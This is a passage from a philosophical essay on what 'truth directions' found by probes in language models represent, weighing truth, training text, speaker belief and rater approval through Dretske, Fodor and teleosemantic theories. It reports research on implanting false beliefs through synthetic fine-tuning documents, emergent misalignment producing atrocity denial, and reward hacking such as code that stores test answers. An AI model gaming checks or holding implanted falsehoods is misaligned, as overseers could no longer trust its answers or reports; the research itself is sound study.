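The same problem arises with the statement "The city of Paris is in France". If Paris had been in Belgium, the researcher would not have labelled the statement true. But suppose she took her labels from a database of cities and had colleagues check them. She would also not have labelled it true if the database had put Paris elsewhere, or if her colleagues had rejected it. So truth, assertion in a text and human approval all pass Deutsch's test.

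Devitt and the philosopher Kim Sterelny concluded that causes fix a name's reference only together with the namer's intentions. If Adam intends to name a species, his name does not refer to a size or colour. Likewise, the researcher intends her label to mark truth, so if she finds "91 is a prime number" among her true statements, she will treat it as an error. But the network may have finished training months before she formed this intention, so her intention cannot settle what the direction represents.

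### Information and the disjunction problem

On Dretske's theory, a state can carry information without anyone assigning it a meaning, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives his definition: a state carries the information that p if the probability of p given the state is 1, provided certain background conditions hold. Some later theorists require only that the state make p more probable. On either version, probes provide evidence about what a network represents. The paper's main example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

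Mistakes are hard to explain on this account. Suppose that dogs cause a certain brain state, and that foxes also cause it in bad light. We want to say that the state means *dog* and that the fox has caused an error. But the state guarantees only that there is a dog or a fox, so on the strict definition it carries the information *dog or fox*, and no error has occurred. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Fodor's version is the best known.

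For a truth feature, popular misconceptions correspond to the foxes. Imagine 500 true statements, 60 of which few people believe, and 500 false ones, 40 of which many people believe. The feature is high on all the true statements and on the 40 popular falsehoods, 540 in total.

| Property | Share of all 1,000 statements | Share of the 540 with a high value |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 92.6% |
| Widely believed | 48% | 88.9% |
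| True or widely believed | 54% | 100% |

Only "true or widely believed" reaches 100%, so that is the information a high value carries on Dretske's definition. The weaker definition fits all three properties equally. The feature is high on every statement that has any of them, so a high value multiplies each share by the same factor, 1/0.54 or about 1.85.

One response is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions. A tree ring indicates a year of growth if the weather was normal, and for a truth feature we could likewise count only plain statements made outside any role-play. This would exclude the cases that motivate the speaker reading, but not the misconceptions, which people state in normal conditions. Fodor also asked why a state that means *dog* in good light should still mean *dog* in bad light, rather than *dog or fox*.

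Dretske responded by appealing to a learning period. A state represents that a dog is present if it carried that information at the end of the period, when a teacher was making sure that only dogs set it off. Any later response to a fox is then an error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. This objection has less force for language models than for children, because developers stop adjusting the weights at a definite time. But developers usually train in stages. Choosing the end of training on general text suggests the text reading, while choosing the end of training on human ratings suggests the approval reading.

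Fodor's other objection is more serious. If a fox had appeared just before the lessons ended, it would have set off the state, so we could equally say that the pupil learned *dog or fox*. With a language model, misleading cases actually occurred during training, because the training text repeats the story that Napoleon was short, and no teacher kept such claims out. We could reply that the developers wanted the model to learn the truth, but the theory was supposed to explain content without appealing to intentions. Teleosemantics instead bases the feature's purpose on what training rewarded it for.

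### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor noticed that the two links in the dog example differ. Foxes set off the state only because they look like dogs and dogs set it off. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but someone who learned to recognise foxes would go on responding to dogs. A symbol "X" means X, on this theory, if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If other things, Ys, also cause "X"s as Ys, their doing so depends asymmetrically on the law in condition 1. Breaking the link from Xs would break the link from Ys, but not the other way round.
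3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not merely a matter of history.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean food.

To apply the theory, let "X" be a high value of the truth feature. On the truth reading, popular falsehoods produce high values only because true statements do. We can test this by imagining that text stopped tracking fact. Suppose Paris were in France but everyone had always written that it was in Belgium. A model trained on those writings would presumably have a feature that was high on "Paris is in Belgium", so the feature would still be linked to the text but no longer to the fact. Now suppose we cut the link from the training text to the feature, perhaps by scrambling the weights. This would also cut the link from fact to feature, because facts about Paris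 can affect the model only through the training text. The fact link therefore depends on the text link and not the reverse, which favours the text reading.

A defender of the truth reading could answer that people write "Paris is in France" because it is, so the text link depends on the fact. This is historically correct, but condition 3 excludes historical dependence, just as it does for Pavlov's bell. If the border moved after the model was finished, so that Paris lay in Belgium, the feature would remain high on "Paris is in France", matching the training text but no longer the fact.

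Fodor's critics found the same problem in perception. Dogs affect the brain only through patterns on the retina, in the ear and so on. If there were just one such pattern, the three conditions would imply that the state means the pattern and not the dog. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory avoids this result, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute both in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. A natural reply is that dogs reach us through many sights and sounds, so no one pattern is essential. But then no link may be fundamental, in which case the conditions don't give the state any meaning.

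This reply has some force for language models. If we deleted every sentence stating that Paris is in France, a model could still infer it from hotel addresses, train timetables and novels, so the feature need not depend on anyone having asserted that statement. But the text reading also covers statements that the training text makes likely, which includes all these indirect routes. Fodor's theory supports the text reading if we may treat the routes together as one link; otherwise, it does not settle the feature's content.

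Asymmetric dependence does not determine whether the feature represents truth or human approval if the model cannot tell the two apart, because each one's link to the feature then depends on the other's. Similarly, before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, both minerals caused people to think of jade, and neither link could have broken without the other.

Critics also pointed out that electrodes could produce almost any brain state without a dog being involved, which would violate condition 2. This is largely hypothetical for people, but researchers do the equivalent whenever they steer a model. Taken literally, condition 2 fails for every feature that can be steered. We therefore can't use Fodor's theory to determine the content of such features, though they may still have content, since his conditions are only sufficient.

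### Facts reach the model through text

All three theories have trouble with the same causal structure. As Goldstein and Levinstein observe, a pure language model connects with the world only through text. Facts influence what people write, and their writing shapes the weights. Once we know the weights and the prompt, the facts tell us nothing further about the activations:

P(activation | weights, prompt, fact) = P(activation | weights, prompt).

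There are partial exceptions, since some models also process images, and a model can calculate that 91 is 7 times 13 even if no one has written it down. For most ordinary facts, though, researchers can change the text without changing the fact, but they cannot expect the feature to respond if they change only the fact.

Such experiments cannot easily establish whether a feature means truth or what the text says. A feature that follows false text may still mean truth, because the text may have caused the model to classify false claims as true. The experiments are often more useful for testing the other rival interpretations.

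### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed the training text directly. They had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presupposed a false claim, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to flat contradictions of science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

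The researchers trained truth probes on 200 unrelated general-knowledge statements and applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the displaced truth as false. The probes met this standard most of the time in most categories, though less often for the most blatant falsehoods. The facts about cakes had not changed, so the documents must have changed how the feature responded to these claims.

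The result counts against a simple version of the approval reading, in which past human ratings determine how the feature responds. No raters took part in the fine-tuning, and earlier raters would presumably have rejected the claim about cakes. But the result doesn't rule out every version of the approval reading, because the model may now predict that people would accept 450°F. The result fits the text reading, since the feature followed the text.

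In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Another 20 facts that they had not implanted brought the total to 60 topics. They trained each probe on 59 topics to separate truths from falsehoods, including the implanted ones, and tested it on the remaining topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

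For most implanted claims, some direction distinguishes them from genuine knowledge even when the standard truth direction does not. Slocum and colleagues warn that this direction may not represent disbelief, because it responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

A simple prompt could also reverse the standard probes' readings, but the models often abandoned these prompted claims when another model argued against them. Models fine-tuned on the documents usually maintained their claims. The same probe reading can therefore occur whether a model's commitment to a claim is stable or temporary.

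Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever claim appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false claims, and each document had its claim in the tag. They then tested the model on claims absent from training and counted an answer as a success if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

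They also looked inside the model, using a method that translates middle-layer activations into the words they point towards. When the original model processed a false claim in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared. In the trained model, these words appeared no more often for false claims than for true ones. This is evidence against a narrow text reading, on which an internal marker of truth or falsehood depends only on what the training text asserted, because no training document had asserted these claims. A broader version remains possible, since the training had taught the model to expect text that agreed with the tag. The evidence is also indirect, because the absence of words like "false" doesn't establish that a truth feature has a high value.

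### Changing the speaker

The speaker reading predicts that the feature will be high on "The Sun orbits the Earth" when a model plays Aristotle. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests this prediction with 15 personas: ten historical figures and five typical people of a given era. For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 falsehoods that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that they would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

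They compared several ways of changing Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning used 300 question-and-answer examples in character. Open Character Training also trained the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice.

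| Training | Rise in probe score on the relevant falsehoods | Defends falsehoods when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe score covers falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators, while the other two figures cover a wider range of statements.

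After persona fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time, but the feature hardly changed. This is good evidence against the speaker reading, at least for ordinary role-play. It also counts against the output reading, because the model's answers changed much more than the feature did.

Under every method, falsehoods that a persona would have believed scored higher on the probe than falsehoods it would have rejected. This held for all 15 personas under both prompting and persona fine-tuning. The feature seems to depend weakly on the speaker and mostly on something else.

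Emergent misalignment is a problem for the narrow text reading. The largest increases were on claims that denied atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. A smaller model showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on insecure code, which presumably contains no claims about history. One explanation is that the model came to simulate a more malicious kind of writer throughout, so the speaker reading may hold here even though it fails for temporary roles.

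These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts reversed the probes. The most likely explanation is a difference in the prompts. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 prompts designed to make each false claim convincing and kept the best, whereas the role-play prompts described a character and left the model to infer what that character believed. The two teams also used different probes and layers. If the prompts do explain the conflict, the feature responds more to the claims in a prompt than to who is supposed to be speaking.

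### Changing the context

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, examined how earlier sentences affect a probe's reading of a later one. In one dataset the sentences described a picture that the model could not see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet". No training text could settle whether the second sentence was true of that picture. For probes trained on examples with supporting premises, the average probability in Llama 2 7B was about 0.5 without a premise, 0.90 after a premise that supported the statement, and 0.10 after one that contradicted it. (These figures are for logistic regression, the most accurate of their methods.)

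The feature can therefore depend on what follows from the prompt, which again counts against an interpretation based only on what the training text asserts. In a larger version of the model, the researchers also moved a premise's activations towards the false end of the direction. This lowered the probability of a statement that followed from the premise by up to about ten percentage points, so the feature's value for one sentence is one of the causes of its value for another.

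Other results fit poorly with the view that the direction represents truth. On a dataset of school science questions, the researchers replaced the relevant premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. Unrelated sentences changed the readings of a logistic regression probe trained without premises about 0.9 times as much as relevant premises did, and random characters changed them about 1.04 times as much. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52. Random characters have no bearing on whether an answer is correct, but they make a text look odd, so the direction may partly measure how natural or likely the text is. The models tested were small ones from 2023, and later models may handle context better.

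### Plausibility

Another possible influence is how plausible a statement sounds to people. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). They averaged the differences in activations between paired sentences that differed only in this respect. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probabilities the model assigned to them.

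The directions also tracked disagreements among people. All participants said that someone could stay awake for 5 hours, 53% said so for 5 days, and 5% for 5 years. Predictions based on the directions were 0.94, 0.67 and 0.25, while predictions based on sentence probability stayed near 0.6 for all three. Lepori and colleagues' results show that models contain features close to what the approval reading requires, and that these features do not just measure how likely a sentence is as text. They were not studying truth probes, so their results do not show that any truth feature means plausibility.

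Plausibility could explain why the most blatant falsehoods were the hardest to implant, although the rest of the training text also contradicts them more often. The role-play results also fit this explanation. After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that the persona would have believed had an average score of 0.43. The fine-tuning had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model played any role. That is well above the score of 0 for ordinary falsehoods, though the comparison is rough because the ordinary falsehoods were simpler statements. Many older books assert claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and these claims also sound plausible, so the text reading and the approval reading could each explain the higher score.

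## Content from selection: what training rewarded the feature for

A truth feature has a fairly high value on the claim about the luminiferous aether. Whether this is an error depends on what the feature is supposed to do. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories about content, an internal state is supposed to do whatever past selection favoured states of its kind for doing, and its content depends on that function. This selection happens through evolution and learning in animals and through training in language models, where developers usually know exactly what they rewarded.

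### Jobs, producers and consumers

The heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is its function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Philosophers call this an etiological account of function, because it defines an item's function by its history, not by what the item can do now. A state whose function is to indicate danger can likewise fail at it, so the account allows for error.

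The American philosopher Ruth Millikan based a theory of content on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains it with an example about beavers. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Millikan calls the first beaver the producer of the signal and the others its consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer a system that controls the muscles. We can then work out the content in three steps:

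1. Find out what the consumer's response is for. Diving keeps beavers from being eaten.
2. Pick out the past occasions on which the response did this job, and so helped to preserve beavers that respond in this way.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to work. There had to be danger at that place and time, so that is what the splash means.

Millikan calls such a requirement a Normal condition, with a capital N because it need not be usual. Even if nine splashes in ten were false alarms, diving at the tenth might have saved enough beavers to keep the habit going. The splash would still mean danger, and the nine false alarms would be errors. On Dretske's informational theory, the splash would not mean danger, because a splash that so often occurs without danger does not carry the information that there is any.

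### What a frog's signal means

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are often flies, but a frog can also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Philosophers disagree about what the signal from the frog's visual system means, and therefore about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

On Millikan's theory, the signal means that food is present. The signal's consumer is the system that controls the tongue. That system's job is to feed the frog, and it fed ancestral frogs only when the signal corresponded to food. Those frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, but several interpreters exclude such conditions from the signal's meaning because the conditions hold whether or not the signal occurs.

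The philosopher Karen Neander focused instead on the system that produces the signal. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection could not have favoured frogs for detecting nutritional value, because no frog's visual system could detect it. Their visual systems can detect size, darkness and movement, so the signal represents those features. The frog can still make errors. If its thalamus, a part of the brain, is damaged, it will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

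The philosopher David Papineau starts with desires. In his theory, the content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and the content of a belief is roughly the condition under which acting on that belief is guaranteed to satisfy our desires. Papineau once doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with determinate content, but in a later version of his theory, the content of a simple signal is whatever condition ensures that the resulting behaviour performs its function.

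| Theory | What fixes the content | Content of the frog's signal | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the consumer's past successes depended on | There is food here | Error |
| Neander | What the producer has the job of responding to | There is something small, dark and moving here | Correct |
| Papineau, earlier | What makes actions satisfy desires | Nothing determinate | Neither |
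| Papineau, later | What ensures that the behaviour does its job | Presumably, there is food here | Error |

The same disagreement would arise over a language model. Suppose a feature responds to an encyclopaedic writing style, and it helped in training because statements in this style were usually true. On Millikan's theory the feature could mean that a statement is true, but on Neander's it would mean that the statement is in that style.

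The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a similar case about the kimu, creatures that enjoy seeing red and so climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which is the only reason the trait spread. Millikan accepts that the inner state that sends them uphill means "fewer snorf that way". Pietroski objects that if we planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Anyone who has to predict how a feature will respond to new statements has a similar reason to prefer Neander's answer, because a falsehood in an encyclopaedic style would produce a high value, whatever had made the feature useful in training.

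### Properties that always occur together

Fodor argued that selection cannot settle such disputes. Suppose the flies in the frog's pond are all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. Snapping at flies would then have been as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could describe the function either way, but if the content depends on which description we choose, the history of selection has not fixed it.

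Neander can reply that selection favours causal sensitivities, and that a frog's eye is sensitive to darkness and movement but not to whether an insect is a fly. Millikan can reply that snapping helped because the prey was nutritious, not because it was dark. Both answers are definite, but they conflict. Other philosophers have combined the properties, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving food", or have chosen the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together, which would be a fly. Some accept that the frog's signal is indeterminate, roughly as a vague word is.

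Even properties that don't always occur together can be hard to separate if each contributed to the same success. Neander's example is a herd of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that increases their uptake of oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so any of them could be its function. A truth feature might similarly help a network to recognise a doubtful text, predict its next words and reduce the loss.

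A related problem is that a signal has causes at different distances. Dretske described bacteria with tiny internal magnets that pull them down towards the oxygen-poor sediment where they thrive. The magnets' function might be to indicate a lack of oxygen or the direction of the magnetic field. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths, the internal magnets are in error only if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen. Neander's solution is to ask which response was a means to the other. Selection favoured frogs that responded to patterns of light because this was a means of responding to prey, so the signal represents the prey's features and not the light.

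Neander's question seems to give the opposite result when applied to language models. In ordinary training, responding to facts benefits a model only because it helps the model predict text.

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski favours a compact version of teleosemantics, on which a symbol means whatever an optimisation process has shaped it to reflect accurately. On this view, although a map and a territory each carry information about the other, the map is about the territory and not the reverse because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory. Each symbol's meaning also depends on its own history, so a love letter scribbled on a map does not change what the map's symbols mean. The optimiser need not have a mind, since evolution can do the shaping. The definition suits neural networks, whose developers write down the quantity they are optimising. But Fodor's problem remains,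 because if a road always ran beside a river, a line the mapmaker adjusted to fit the road would fit the river equally well.

### Predicting the next token

Training adjusts a single network rather than selecting among competing ones. After each batch of text, the training algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Many teleosemanticists nevertheless count learning as a source of functions. Justin Garson, for example, argues that a process can create functions just by retaining some items and not others, even if nothing reproduces. On these broader views, a feature has a function if training strengthened or retained it because of something it did. The layers that compute the feature are then the producer, and the later layers that use it are the consumer.

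In the first and longest stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p. Suppose that 70% of the texts that compare Napoleon with other men of his time call him short, and 30% call him average. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of

0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

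A model that follows the facts and assigns a probability of 0.1 to "short" and 0.9 to "average" has an average penalty of about 1.64. Fodor's objection depends on properties that always occur together, but pre-training text often differs from the truth, and the algorithm always rewards matching the text. The selection history therefore favours the reading on which the feature represents what the text says rather than what is true.

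This argument is about the model's outputs, but an internal state might have helped the model by tracking something else. Similarly, evolution rewards reproduction, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make this point by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it acquires by doing so. Their main example is the Othello network, which was rewarded only for predicting moves but predicted them by keeping track of the board. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model's internal structure has content by resembling the world only if the model exploits the resemblance, so that the resemblance helps explain the model's success.

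Truth could help a network predict text, much as the board state helps a network predict Othello moves, if careful writers mostly stated truths and careless ones repeated popular errors. The network could then predict what both kinds of writer would say by combining a truth feature with an estimate of how careful the writer was. Whether networks do anything like this depends on how their truth features develop.

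### How a truth encoding arises

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that truth features arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict what comes next.

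They tested this idea in a miniature world where every training text consisted of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the final attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, it saves

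H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are, which was the proportion in the main experiment.

A one-layer network learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised each subject's correct attribute and predicted it with near certainty, even when the first statement in the text was false. A linear classifier began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement. The encoding of truth therefore appeared at about the time the network began to benefit from it, which is the kind of history teleosemantics requires. When every training text was true, this network never developed the encoding.

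However, a simpler network with fixed attention separated true texts from false ones even when it was trained only on true texts. That training could not have rewarded the network for telling the two apart, so on an etiological account the separation was a by-product with no function. Two networks can therefore contain similar truth directions even though only one of those directions has the function of marking truth.

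Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the encoding works. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorised for a subject and compares it with the attribute in the text. If they match, parts of the activation cancel out, which shrinks it. A normalisation step then scales every activation to the same length. This amplifies what is left, including the prediction of the next attribute, so the network becomes more confident. If the attributes do not match, nothing cancels, and the prediction stays spread over several attributes.

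In this small circuit, the producer is the comparison, which responds to whether the statement matches what the network memorised. On Neander's theory, that match is the content. The consumer is the step that sets the network's confidence, and it succeeds when the rest of the text also agrees with what the network memorised. On Millikan's theory, the content is therefore closer to "this text keeps to the usual associations". Both contents are versions of the text reading, because the network memorised whatever was most frequent in its training texts. If nearly all of those texts had given Rome as the capital of France, the same mechanism would have marked Paris as the error.

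The experiment counts against several other readings, at least as accounts of how this encoding arose. The miniature world contained no words for "yes" or "true", so the encoding cannot have begun as a disposition to say them. It also contained no raters, so the encoding cannot have begun as a representation of their judgements. If the feature tracked what the speaker believes, it would be high for the statements of a consistently wrong speaker, but each of those statements would produce a mismatch. The training history also counts against the flipped reading. The consumer becomes more confident when the feature is at its "true" end, and this reduced the loss only because such texts usually continued with the memorised attribute.

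It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences, and these models went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, the correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable when the statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. But the researchers describe their mechanism as one route to a truth encoding, probably not the only one.

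Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. It comes from news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were labelled false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. Such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that two things did not happen would therefore add to the clustering without containing any falsehoods.

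### Rewards from raters and from automatic checks

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on human preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simple case in which judges compare pairs of answers only for factual accuracy, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. They argue that this process selects internal states for the information they carry about the world, which gives those states the function of carrying it. On their view, a model that still makes things up is misrepresenting the world, because its states are failing to perform their function, as a damaged heart fails to pump blood.

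The example leaves out the judges' mistakes. If hurried judges prefer an answer that calls 91 prime, training will strengthen whatever internal state produced it. A pellet that fools a frog doesn't feed it, so selection never rewarded snapping at pellets, but a false answer that fools the judges receives the full reward. Where truth and approval differ, this training history therefore favours the reading that the feature represents approval.

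One could reply that, on Millikan's theory, a reward for a false answer may be an accident that does not affect the feature's content. If judges mostly preferred true answers because they knew the facts, truth helps explain most of the reward. This reply is reasonable when judges check answers against reliable sources, but it weakens as questions become too hard for them to check. And approval explains the reward in every case, even when the judges were wrong. Demski's version raises a further difficulty, since shaping an answer to please a judge is not the same as shaping it to be accurate.

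Developers also use rewards that a program can compute, for example by running the model's code against tests, sending a proof to a proof checker or recording who won a game. A misconception about a programming language earns no reward if it makes the code fail, however often people repeat it and however many raters would accept it. This history therefore counts against both the text reading and the approval reading. The rival it favours is that the feature marks what the checker will accept, which is close to the approval reading.

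How far this rival, acceptance by the checker, differs from truth depends on the checker. If the checker runs test cases, a program that stores their answers will pass without solving the problem, and training will reward it. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so acceptance and validity never differ on the steps it examines, and Fodor's problem returns in its original form. It matters little in that case which of the two the feature represents, because a feature that correctly predicted acceptance would also correctly predict validity. Games are closest to the frog's situation, because training rewards the outcome itself, winning, rather than someone's opinion of it.

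| Training | What earned the reward | A case where truth and the reward came apart | Reading that the history favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Matching the text | Texts that call Napoleon short | Text reading |
| Human ratings | The raters' preference | Hurried raters who accept that 91 is prime | Approval reading |
| Automatic checks | Passing the check | Code that stores the answers to the tests | Approval reading, with a program as the rater |

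As with Dretske's learning period, we need to know which stage of training counts. Biologists have a similar question about traits such as penguin flippers, which descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight. On "modern history" accounts, recent selection determines a trait's function, so flippers are not for flying. Similarly, a network feature would get its function from the latest stage of training in which it affected the reward. If training on human ratings strengthened the truth feature because it helped to please raters, then the feature acquired a new function. If the feature made no difference at that stage, it would keep its old function, or perhaps lose it. Automatic checks also cover only some subjects, so a reward for correct proofs may not have affected how the feature responds to statements about Paris.

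### Whose selection history is it?

Philosophers who apply teleosemantics to language models disagree about whether the models' states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying it, and that language models can meet both conditions. The information can reach a model indirectly, just as most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any. For the selection condition, they rely mainly on training for factual accuracy and, more tentatively, on prediction in restricted domains such as board games.

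Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively minor procedure, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content doesn't depend on having impressive abilities, since many simple organisms have states with content. This answers the objection well, but it defends only the claim that fine-tuning can give states some content about the world. It doesn't establish that a truth feature means truth.

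*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) takes a less optimistic view. It argues that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in annotations of the model's outputs. This is close to the text reading for pre-training and the approval reading for fine-tuning. The miniature world fits the claim about pre-training well, because "Paris" counted as true there only because it was often paired with France. Simple co-occurrence is a weaker explanation of the experiment in which a truth probe classified statements about an unseen picture by whether they followed from an earlier sentence. To explain that result, a defender of the paper's view would have to include statistics about how whole passages continue.

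Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that tracks flies badly goes hungry, so the same animal represents the world and suffers from its mistakes. With a language model, these roles are separate. A rater judges the model's text using their own experience of the world, and the model receives only a numerical score. Cojocariu concludes that a model's connection to the world comes entirely from its raters.

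Borrowing content from human selectors doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. A farmer might breed dogs to find truffles and feed only the successful ones. The farmer's judgement decides which dogs do well, yet it would be strange to deny that the dogs' states are about truffles. If fakes regularly fooled the farmer, though, we would wonder whether the dogs were detecting truffles or merely things that the farmer accepts. Human selectors can give a state content about the world, provided that they reward the right thing in cases where the candidate contents differ, as they do for fakes.

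Unlike a language model, the dogs also smell truffles directly, and Cojocariu has a separate argument about that difference. If settlers took a language model to Mars, their use of "outside" would soon change, because going outside would be deadly. The model would keep suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until it was trained on text from Mars. Cojocariu infers that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself. This supports the text reading, but a teleosemanticist could also call the suggestion an error, because a state that acquired its function on Earth can misrepresent conditions on Mars, just as a traveller's beliefs can be out of date.

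Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) raise the possibility that a model's contents do not correspond to human concepts at all. A truth feature might represent something like "agrees with what reliable-looking texts say, unless the prompt indicates otherwise", which nobody has a word for. Such a content would partly fit several of the readings but match none exactly.

### Identical weights, different histories

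If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can represent different things. The standard example is Swampman, a perfect replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson created by an accidental collision of particles. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but he has no history of selection, so on standard teleosemantic theories none of his states has any content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the corresponding result for language models. They also consider two models with the same weights. Developers pre-trained one and then trained it on human preferences, while the other reached the same weights by luck through pre-training alone. States that get their content from pre-training have it in both models, but states that get it from preference training have it only in the first.

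If the truth feature acquired a new function in the first model because it helped to please raters, then on the analysis above it would mean approval in that model and agreement with the text in the other. The two models still compute the same activations and give the same answers for every input, so a probe would return the same scores on both, and steering, ablation or an interchange intervention would have the same effects. Only records of the training, not tests on the weights, could reveal the difference in content.

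Defenders of teleosemantics can point out that other facts also depend on history, such as whether one animal is the offspring of another. Millikan and Neander argue that intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, like the intuition someone in 1700 might have had that there could be water without H2O. Papineau replies that Swampman does not exist, and that teleosemantics is a theory about what content is in the actual world. Copying a model's file does not produce a real Swampman either, because the copy's weights come from the original's training. But developers could create a milder version of the problem if two different courses of training left a feature and everything connected to it in the same state.

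*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes replacing training history with "deployment functions", which come from what people design or use a system to do. A part of the system has a deployment function if it helps the system do this, even if nobody knows how. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures. On this account, forming those structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them. If two identical models both answer factual questions for their users, their truth features have the same function regardless of how the models were trained.

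This handles the case of identical weights, but it makes content depend on a different fact outside the network, namely how the network is used. If one company used the weights to answer factual questions and another used them to write advertisements, the same feature could have different content in each case. We would still have to decide whether the feature contributes to good answers by tracking truth or by tracking what reliable texts say, which is Fodor's problem again.

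## Steering: adding the direction and watching the output

Steering can't tell us how a network was trained, but it can reveal what a feature does. If h is the activation at some layer, v is a direction and α is a number that sets the strength, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. With a truth direction, a positive α moves the activation towards the true end and a negative α moves it towards the false end.

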